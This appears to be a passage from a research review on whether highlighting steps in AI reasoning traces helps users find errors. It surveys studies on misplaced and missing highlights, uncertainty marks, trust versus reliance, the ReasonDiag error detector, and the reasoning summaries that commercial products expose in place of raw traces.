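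Influence-based highlights could have helped with some of the errors that readers missed in the first experiment. Suppose the model usually calculates 17 × 241 correctly but made a mistake this time. Rollouts started before the multiplication would mostly end in 4,097, and those started after it would mostly end in 4,100, so the multiplication would be highlighted. But the highlights would not mark a multiplication error that the model makes almost every time, or a consistent misreading of the Bavarian question.

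A well-placed highlight would show which step determined the answer, but it would look the same whether that step was right or wrong, unless the highlighting method had access to the correct answer. Users would still have to check the step, and the highlight might make them more likely to accept it, as it seems to have done in the first experiment.

A direct test would need at least three versions of the same trace: one unmarked, one with the most influential steps highlighted, and one with the same number of random steps highlighted. The random version is needed because colour alone might make people read faster or accept more answers. If the share of wrong answers that users accept fell from 28% to 18%, detecting the change reliably would require about 275 judgements of wrong answers per version, or 55 people judging five each. In practice, the test would need somewhat more because one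 person's judgements are not independent.

The traces would also have to be long. Readers can check a solution with four to seven steps line by line, so knowing which step had the most influence saves them little work.

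## Studies of wrong highlights and lost trust

No one has yet tested influence-based highlights on users, so the best evidence about bad ones comes from related research on textbooks, crowd work, code and medical answers. This research covers three kinds of failure. In the flower-bed trace, step 1 determined the answer of $120, so a highlight on the perimeter in step 4 would be misplaced, and leaving step 1 unmarked would be an omission. The third failure occurs when the highlighter correctly marks step 1 but the answer is wrong because the 12 m side is the longest one.

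Experiments on textbooks and crowd work mostly concern misplaced highlights, while a study of programmers has the most useful figures on missing highlights. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues mostly illustrates the third failure, since students accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights, even though the highlights were accurate in most of the published examples.

### Misplaced highlights in textbooks and crowd work

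*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2009 study in which Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez found that inappropriate highlights could impair reading comprehension. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak divided readers by cognitive style and found that irrelevant highlights significantly lowered comprehension in one group. Later textbook research also found that students often misjudged how well they had understood a badly highlighted passage, so they may not realise that the highlights have harmed their comprehension.

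Ramírez and colleagues varied the quality of highlights. They paid 1,337 online workers to classify scientific abstracts and product reviews, for example by deciding whether a paper involved technology for online social interaction. Other workers had supplied the highlights, and two researchers graded them. A "bad" highlight could lead a reader to the wrong decision, a "neutral" one gave no useful information, and a "good" one contained enough information to decide. Some workers saw no highlights, while others saw sets of documents in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% had useful highlights.

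Useful highlights saved time but did not significantly raise accuracy. On the reviews, the median decision took 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful and 15.6 seconds without highlights. Workers whose highlights were useful in only a third of the reviews were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights.

The F1 scores for the technology question show which highlights worsened workers' performance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Without highlights, workers scored 0.717.

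| Documents with useful highlights | Bad highlight | Neutral highlight | Good highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.744 |

Workers did only slightly worse with neutral highlights but much worse with bad ones. Misplaced highlights therefore seem to do much more harm when they point towards a wrong answer than when they are merely irrelevant.

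The size of the drop may be misleading, though, because F1 depends on how many documents have "yes" as the correct answer. Suppose only 2 of 20 papers involve such technology, and a worker says yes to both and to 4 others. The worker is right about 16 of the 20 papers, but the F1 score is only 0.5. Bad highlights may well have been more common on papers where the correct answer was "no", since a phrase that looks like evidence is most misleading there.

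Workers who saw only useless highlights were surprisingly fast, with a median time of 18.5 seconds on the technology question, compared with 32.5 seconds for workers without highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere, but the workers may simply have read less. If they had ignored the highlights, they should have scored about as well as workers who had none, yet they scored far lower on documents with bad highlights.

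Highlights from software did worse than those from people. Depending on the method and the question, 18% to 62% were useful. On the technology question, the three methods gave scores of 0.677 to 0.684, compared with 0.733 without highlights. One method looked for a passage that answered the question and often marked something even when the paper had none. A reasoning highlighter that has to mark one step in every trace would have the same problem, and the earlier tests of critics suggest that its mark would be wrong on most correct answers.

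Some of this probably carries over to model reasoning. In both this study and the one by Nguyen and colleagues, highlights sped people up more reliably than they improved their accuracy. Wrong highlights are riskier in reasoning traces because readers usually can't tell whether a marked step influenced the answer, so they have much less chance to learn to distrust the highlights. A worker who sees a highlighted phrase about statistical methods, by contrast, can tell that it has nothing to do with social technology.

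### Uncertain code and missing highlights

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers each corrected three flawed programs from OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on the tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. The researchers identified these likely edits by having six other people correct each program beforehand and marking the tokens that at least four of them changed.

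The two methods can mark very different things. In one example, the low-probability method highlighted a function name that was fine, though many other names would have worked too. The edit-based method highlighted a 1 that should have been −1.

Programmers took an average of 8.6 minutes with edit-based highlights, 9.6 minutes with low-probability highlights and 9.3 minutes with none. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. Their programs passed 50%, 30% and 38% of the tests respectively, but those differences could be due to chance. Low-probability highlights hardly changed what people edited. Programmers left 73.9% of low-probability tokens alone when they were highlighted and 76.8% when they weren't. They left 35.3% of the tokens that others had edited alone when those were highlighted, compared with 53.5% when there were no highlights.

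People can evidently ignore highlights that look pointless, so some misplaced highlights are fairly harmless. But the success of the edit-based highlights is a best case, because they came from people who had already solved the same problems.

Omissions could do more harm if users assume that unmarked text is correct. One programmer who didn't want a "sea of color" said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". Programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged in the edit-based version, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in the version without highlights. This seems to support the worry, although the unmarked tokens were also the least likely to need changes.

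A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. With edit-based highlights, programmers left 75.3% of all tokens alone, which implies that about 22.8% of tokens had a highlight:

(87.1 − 75.3) / (87.1 − 35.3) ≈ 0.228.

If u is the percentage of the remaining tokens that programmers left alone when there were no highlights at all, then

0.228 × 53.5 + 0.772 × u = 79.3, so u ≈ 86.9.

The figures for these tokens are 87.1% with highlights elsewhere and 86.9% without. The calculation does not adjust for small differences in who worked on which program, but it shows no sign that programmers neglected the unmarked code.

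The study contains one weaker hint that people neglected code that wasn't highlighted. In a program that converts numbers to base 7, changing only the highlighted tokens passed the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted that mistake, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. These groups are far too small to show that the highlights made people stop early.

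Programmers can also test their code by running it, but people reading a medical answer often have no similar way to check it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain claims, warns that users may reasonably infer that someone has checked the unmarked text. The method is least likely to mark a false claim that the model repeats every time, just as rollouts can miss an outdated fencing price.

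Even counting omissions is difficult. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that mark unsupported statements, people marked 2,524 passages as errors where the tools made no overlapping mark. About 64% of these were labelling mistakes by the people. Most of the other 900 or so were overgeneralisations or unsupported details, which readers can also easily overlook.

### Uncertainty marks on other kinds of answer

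Two later experiments also marked words that the model had given a low probability. As in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the marks didn't clearly improve people's decisions, but the two experiments' results differed on whether the marks made people more or less willing to follow the model.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered law-school logic questions, received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw plain advice, a second saw advice with uncertain words marked in pink or red, a third saw a standing reminder to verify the advice, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The figures below cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

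| Display | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Uncertainty highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The highlights significantly reduced the use of bad advice (p = 0.01). They also seem to have reduced the use of good advice by 14 points, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1). If the advice were good in 80% of disagreements and people behaved the same way, they would choose correctly 62% of the time with plain advice and 54% with highlights. With highlights, people also gained more confidence after wrong decisions than after right ones.

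*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is an odd reading, because the highlights did change behaviour. They made people more reluctant to follow any advice, including advice that would have helped them.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found the opposite on medical questions. Their 192 participants saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. With uncertain words shaded red, people agreed with 88.6% of right answers and 57.3% of wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% without shading. Agreement rose by about six points in both cases, so people trusted the model more without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

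The difference may arise because people in the first experiment had already committed to another answer, and the highlights gave them a reason to keep it. People in the medical experiment had no earlier answer to defend. If a model is confident about most of a wrong answer, shading a few words may also make the rest look reliable. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

Villavicencio and colleagues also tested uncertainty at the level of reasoning steps, which is closer to highlighting a trace. They showed people a central claim connected to the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. This didn't change how often people agreed with the model, but they checked outside sources less. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 64.6% against 65.7% without the uncertainty information.

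The researchers suggest that a clear display may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people relied more on the model's own account of its uncertainty, which would be dangerous when that account is wrong. The step-level version used a diagram while the word-level version used shading, so the experiment can't separate the effect of marking steps from that of the diagram.

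### Trust before and after users learn of an error

Wrong highlights would probably erode trust, but only after people find out that something is wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) measured trust before and after that discovery. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources, and others had no indicator. Participants rated the answer and then learned whether it was correct.

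Before learning this, people rated correct and incorrect answers as almost equally accurate, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. The wrong plant advice was to water the plant every day, and the wrong physics answer multiplied mass by force instead of dividing force by mass. People's trust in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 1.94 after they learned the truth.

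The type of indicator had a small effect on trust beforehand and no significant effect afterwards. This fits poorly with interviews for the same study, in which several people predicted that high confidence in a wrong answer would seriously damage their trust. One said, "I would probably not use AI again." But the comparison between types of indicator combines high and low confidence, so it could hide an extra loss of trust after a wrong answer given with high confidence.

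A large fall in trust after one error isn't necessarily good calibration. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who stops trusting it because of one bad answer about a house plant trusts it too little. Participants reported their trust right after learning of the error and didn't have to decide whether to follow another answer.

Highlights can reveal errors as well as hide them. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, a 2024 study, compared plain answers with answers that used colour to show how factual each phrase was. People trusted the coloured answers more and found them easier to check. But those who had rated a flawed answer as highly accurate trusted the model less once the colours exposed its errors. The study assumed that the factuality scores were reliable, so this fall in trust was justified. If the scores were unreliable,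 the same colours could make people distrust a correct answer.

None of these experiments told users that a highlight had been wrong and then measured whether they followed the next one, so the claim that wrong highlights erode trust is plausible but largely untested. There is better evidence for the opposite danger, that users will keep trusting wrong highlights, because people often fail to notice errors. A wrong highlight on a trace is probably even harder to recognise than a wrong answer, since users would need to know how the model would have answered without the highlighted step.

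### Lower trust without less reliance

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperTrail* that stated trust (what people report on a questionnaire) and reliance (what they do with an answer) could each change without the other. Their system splits a chatbot's answers about scientific papers into claims and matches these with evidence. It shows which claims from the papers the answer includes and which relevant ones it omits. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it for one editing task and a version with ordinary source citations for another.

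Trust in the model averaged 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.015). To measure reliance, the researchers compared the model's draft with each participant's final text:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes) / (number of words in the longer text).

The calculation ignores common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing, and 0.75 means they changed about a quarter of the remaining words. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, so people who trusted the model less did not edit its text more.

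With 26 people, this comparison could reliably detect only changes of more than about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest change in reliance. The measure also counts all changes, whether or not they corrected an error. A person who fixed one false number would score almost 1, while someone who rephrased every sentence but kept the false number would score much lower.

Participants also had practical reasons not to edit. They had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and they rated PaperTrail less usable than the version with citations. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have trusted the text more after checking it, which would have cancelled out extra caution in others. Any of these could explain why lower trust didn't lead to more editing, and a longer trial might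 have given a different result.

Lower trust scores still don't prove that highlights protect users. Highlights can also increase agreement without significantly changing people's stated confidence in the model's answers, as word-level shading did in the medical experiment.

### Remedies and their costs

Asking users to answer first should make them rely less on highlights. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, every participant answered first, so the experiment can't show how much this helped. Even after answering first, people given plain advice followed 56% of the bad advice that contradicted their own answer. Answering first also takes time and works poorly when users know too little to form a view. Participants' first answers to the logic questions were right only 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

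The reminder to verify, a single sentence on the screen, was the only remedy in that experiment that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice on the logic questions (p = 0.04). It didn't significantly improve that balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The researchers also warn that users may learn to ignore a message that appears every time, which the experiment couldn't test because each person saw only four pieces of advice.

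Making users work out the model's answer reduced the use of bad advice by 19 points on the logic questions. On the bean task, users who had to do this spent nearly twice as long with the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those given plain advice. The share who moved their answers at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. This approach might suit an exam tutor but would annoy someone who only wants an answer.

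Readers can also do their own highlighting. In two experiments with textbook passages and 30 college students each, the harm from inappropriate highlights disappeared when the students traced the text with a finger or marked it with a blue highlighter. *Using an Electronic Highlighter to Eliminate the Negative Effects* (Gier, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to text on a screen. Highlighting a textbook passage takes little effort, but few people will highlight all of a 144-sentence trace, and doing so would remove the time saving that makes highlights attractive.

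Another option is to show how uncertain each highlight is. Ramírez and colleagues came close to testing this by combining the highlights of several workers. They marked a word if at least a third of the workers had chosen it, and used a stronger colour when more of them agreed. Classification scores were slightly higher than without highlights on all three questions, for example 0.727 compared with 0.717 on the technology question. But individual workers were not significantly more accurate, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the varying colour from the effect of combining several workers' highlights. A general caution seems too weak, because the instructions for every highlighted version already stressed that the highlights *might* help, and bad ones still did harm.

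Combining highlights from several sources works only if most of the sources are good. When Ramírez and colleagues combined the three software methods, the score on the technology question was 0.685, well below the 0.733 without highlights. For reasoning traces, the methods that measure influence agree so weakly that highlighting only the steps they agree on would leave very few highlights.

A highlighter can also leave a trace unmarked when it isn't confident enough. Ramírez and colleagues recommend this because good highlights did little to improve accuracy and bad ones reduced it. This causes more omissions, so the interface would have to make clear that unmarked steps are unchecked. *SpanUQ* recommends such a message for its own marks, but the closest one tested in these experiments was the reminder in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which was about the whole answer.

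## Interviews, prototypes and records of real use

Leaving uncertain traces unmarked protects users from bad highlights, but they may not want this. Before building a tool for finding errors in traces, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). Each read a trace that contained errors, tried to find and explain the errors, and described what made this difficult.

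### What users ask for

The nine participants checked different parts of the trace. One first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Many found the trace too long and badly organised. Four couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. They recommended shorter traces with the assumptions and turning points highlighted, and one wanted a tool that reviews every step and flags possible errors.

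Rollouts could find the turning points but can miss assumptions such as the $4 fencing price, so highlighting both would require more than one method.

The group was unusually technical, though, with five researchers in language technology or related fields, two engineers and a data scientist. The only participant without a technical role was also the only one who rarely read traces. Chen and colleagues chose experienced users because popular products hide most of the reasoning, so ordinary users have had little chance to develop habits for checking it.

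For *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) interviewed five business professionals with 8 to 20 years of experience in fields such as banking and construction, and heard similar requests. Three wanted to see the model's assumptions and the alternatives it had considered. Two wanted precise references, and one of them said, "show me exactly where, which table and which data point."

The researchers' prototype lists the model's assumptions beside evidence from a report that the user supplies. It switches off any assumption with too little support, and the user can switch it back on. The model then continues from only the assumptions that are switched on, so the user's choices affect the later reasoning, unlike highlights on a finished trace.

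Thirteen people made one decision with this prototype and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who didn't know which tool each person had used preferred the written reasons for decisions made with the prototype. Their ratings are better evidence than the users' own opinions. But the prototype also drafts a summary of the reasons, so better writing may account for some of the difference.

### Marking suspected errors

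Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, marks steps that look wrong instead of steps that influenced the answer. It treats each sentence as a step and processes the trace in four stages:

1. A language model sorts the sentences into the eight categories that Bogdan and colleagues used. It also picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim, such as "Paris is the capital of France".
2. For each checkable sentence, a model lists the earlier sentences that support it. These links form a "premise tree".
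3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims. It flags a claim if the evidence is against it, conflicting or missing.
4. A language model translates each conclusion and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests the logic.

Chen and colleagues illustrate why both checks are needed with a question about how many years passed between the Hubble Space Telescope's launch and 2025. The model wrongly gives the launch year as 1992, then subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so only the fact check can catch the error.

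The usual way to test whether a conclusion C follows from premises P₁ to Pₖ is to ask whether all the premises could be true while C is false. In symbols, C follows if

P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₖ ∧ ¬C

has no solution, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The flower-bed question gives a right-angled bed with sides of 5 m and 12 m. That could be true even if the 12 m side were the longest, so step 1 doesn't follow, and this test would flag it.

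ReasonDiag may not run this test. Chen and colleagues seem to describe combining the premises with C itself and reporting an error if there is no solution. That would catch contradictions but not unsupported assumptions, so step 1 would pass because it is compatible with the question. But they also report that any unstated assumption triggers an error. The difference matters here because step 1 determined the answer.

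If ReasonDiag uses the usual test, it would flag step 1 and the false sum in step 2. It would probably also flag step 3, because √169 doesn't follow from a sum of 159. The fact check might flag the $4 price. ReasonDiag also outlines in red every step that depends on a flagged one, so the final total would appear to depend on the false sum, although rollouts would show that the sum had no effect. The outlines represent logical dependence that a language model inferred from the text, not measured influence. Even so, these marks could help the gardener more than a highlight on step 1 alone, because they might also draw attention to the price.

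The interface has two linked diagrams. The first shows every step along a line. Red arcs run forward from suspected errors to the steps that depend on them, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps they question. The second diagram groups the steps under short summaries and connects premises to conclusions. Clicking a red step shows the evidence against it or the premises behind it, and the full text is available alongside.

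Users can also filter steps by importance. One of the two measures is PageRank, a formula for ranking web pages by their links, which ReasonDiag applies to the links in the premise tree. It therefore ranks steps by their place in the argument. Chen and colleagues didn't compare this ranking with rollouts.

One participant, a mathematics student, used the tool on a 97-step trace. She selected the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had planned to borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. Another participant examined a question about baseball statistics. The model gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established a few steps later without any new evidence.

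### How often the error marks are right

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's detector on 13 traces in which people had checked 1,171 sentences. On average, it found 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its marks were correct. GPT-5, given a simple prompt asking whether each sentence was wrong, found fewer errors but gave fewer false alarms. Its average F1 score was higher, at 0.470 compared with 0.386 for ReasonDiag.

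The published results for each trace show that the length of the trace matters a great deal:

| Traces | ReasonDiag precision | ReasonDiag recall | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Eight with under 100 checkable sentences | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Five with over 100 checkable sentences | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The five long traces averaged 140 checkable sentences. If such a trace contained ten real errors, ReasonDiag would find about nine and also mark nearly 70 correct sentences, so more than half of the checkable sentences would be red. Errors may be rarer in long traces, which would lower any detector's precision, but GPT-5's precision fell much less than ReasonDiag's.

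Chen and colleagues attribute about 44% of these false alarms to error propagation, in which the detector wrongly flags an early step and then flags later steps that depend on it. A user who sees that the first flag is wrong can dismiss the rest fairly quickly.

They designed the detector to favour recall, arguing that a missed error forces users to search the whole trace, whereas a false alarm only adds one more step to check. This is reasonable when the marks cover a small part of the trace, but much less so when they cover half of it. False alarms could also lead people to reject correct answers or start ignoring the marks, but the study didn't test for either effect.

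### High ratings and unimproved judgement

Sixteen people recruited at a university then tried ReasonDiag on two traces, both of which contained errors, and rated it on a seven-point scale. Its average ratings were 6.25 for locating faulty steps, 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct, and 5.44 for the display of how errors spread. One participant complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

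Chen and colleagues' interviews can't support their conclusion that ReasonDiag helps more than plain text does, because no comparison group read plain text and the paper doesn't report how many errors participants found.

Schröppel's *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) did include a comparison group. In his system, the model writes self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it refers to. If users find a mistake in a step, they can comment on it, and the model rewrites the solution from there.

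In an online experiment, 37 people used this system and 43 read an ordinary chain of thought. Each checked four grade-school word problems, two of which the model had solved incorrectly.

| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
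| Wrong answers successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but those in trust, judgement and correction were not. The paper's abstract reports only the two significant results from the user study.

Schröppel analysed the ratings with one-sided tests, which count only improvements, and judgement and correction with two-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the result for usefulness would no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.09). The published standard errors imply a change in judgement accuracy between a loss of 17 points and a gain of 5, so a large improvement is unlikely.

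The correction rates leave out participants who never recognised a wrong answer. Of the 37 people with self-contained steps, 13 recognised at least one, compared with 24 of the 43 people with an ordinary chain of thought. This difference (p ≈ 0.06 in a simple test) is suggestive evidence that self-contained steps made errors harder to notice.

Schröppel suggests that length may be the problem. Self-contained steps have to repeat their context, and the responses were about three times as long, at roughly 1,090 tokens instead of 345. The users in Chen and colleagues' survey had asked for clearer links between steps and for shorter traces, but this design made the links clearer by making the traces longer.

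Interviews and ratings can show what people need, where an interface confuses them and which version they prefer. An accuracy score would not have revealed that the crossing lines were unreadable. But people's sense that a tool helps them judge answers is weak evidence that it does, as Schröppel's results show. The evidence for the interactive formats is stronger because Zhou and colleagues measured whether people found the faulty step.

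### How people question answers in practice

Participants in a study know they are supposed to check the answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines what people do outside a study, using 489,283 chatbot answers and the message each user sent next. Some came from publicly shared conversations with several chatbots, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers use their conversations.

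A language model classified the users' messages. About 369,000 of them responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of those questioned it. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking, such as asking for a source, from challenging, such as offering a correction.

This questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had rates above 70%. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%).

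Some records include reasoning text along with the answer. When reasoning text was present, the ratio of checking to challenging was 12% lower in the publicly shared conversations and 16% higher in the ChatGPT conversations. The two collections involved different users, models and ways of recording reasoning, any of which might explain the contrast. The ratio compares two kinds of questioning, so it can't show whether reasoning made users question more answers overall. Because the records don't include clicks, they can't show whether anyone opened a source or checked the answer elsewhere.

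Asking the chatbot to check its own claim is a weak test because the same system gives the reply. Users often had little else to check the claim against. Almost 32% of the answers appeared to invoke research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual check suggests that the share invoking an authority was nearer 21%.

The 28.7% rate may understate how often users scrutinized answers, because some may have checked elsewhere before continuing, and the data exclude anyone who left after reading the answer. Questioning more answers helps users only if they question incorrect ones. Biswas and Lin didn't determine which answers were right, so it's unclear from these records whether users did that.

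### What commercial products show

A highlighter can only mark reasoning that the product displays, and the best-known products display little of it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can instead get a summary written by a different model. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 leave out the summary unless the developer requests it, and may refuse requests to put their internal reasoning in the answer.

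OpenAI likewise offers developers optional summaries but not the raw reasoning, according to its documentation. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that are off by default and sometimes empty. Elsewhere, Google calls them "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

Chen and colleagues compared what seven companies showed in March 2026. The table combines their findings with newer documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

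| Company | What developers receive | What chatbot users saw in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary, on request for newer models | Summary |
| OpenAI | Summary on request | Summary |
| Google | Summary on request | Summary |
| xAI | No reasoning (March 2026) | Summary |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Full trace (March 2026) | Full trace |

Chen and colleagues listed Anthropic as giving developers the raw reasoning, but its current documentation contradicts this. Developers can also get full traces from models they run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return them from the company's open models and notes that its hosted models don't provide them.

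### Why highlights don't transfer to a summary

Rollouts measure the effect of steps in the trace, and a summary contains different sentences. Write s₁ to sₙ for the steps in the hidden trace and z₁ to zₘ for the sentences in the summary. The model draws its answer a from

p(a | question, s₁, …, sₙ).

The summary isn't part of this formula, and Anthropic confirms that the model doing the reasoning never receives it. Deleting z₃ would therefore not change the answer, even if z₃ describes important reasoning. To highlight summary sentences by influence, a developer would have to score the hidden steps and then match each sentence to the steps it describes.

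An outside developer can't do the first part, because it requires continuing the hidden trace from the middle. Running rollouts from the summary with an open model would only show how that model responds to the summary. The company that runs the original model could score the hidden steps, but matching them to the summary's sentences would still lose information.

Suppose one summary sentence covers two steps. The first lowers the chance of the final answer from 0.9 to 0.5, and the second raises it back to 0.9. Their advantages are −0.4 and +0.4, so the sentence has an advantage of zero. A highlighter would leave it unmarked even though it covers a wrong turn and a recovery. Giving the sentence the larger of the two scores would avoid this, but the user still couldn't see which step caused the highlight.

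The summary may also omit the decisive step. A summary of the flower-bed trace might say that the model found the third side, added up the perimeter and multiplied it by the price of fencing. The position of the right angle, set in step 1, determined the $120 total, but that summary doesn't mention it. Highlighting the closest sentence would lead the gardener to check arithmetic that didn't decide the answer.

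Suspected errors are easier to mark in a summary because readers can check a claim wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues expect ReasonDiag to work on summaries with dozens of steps or short explanations, though in less detail. But a summary could leave out the false sum of 159, or the model writing it could introduce a new mistake. A red mark would then give users a reason to check the answer, but they couldn't tell whether the error came from the original reasoning or the summary.
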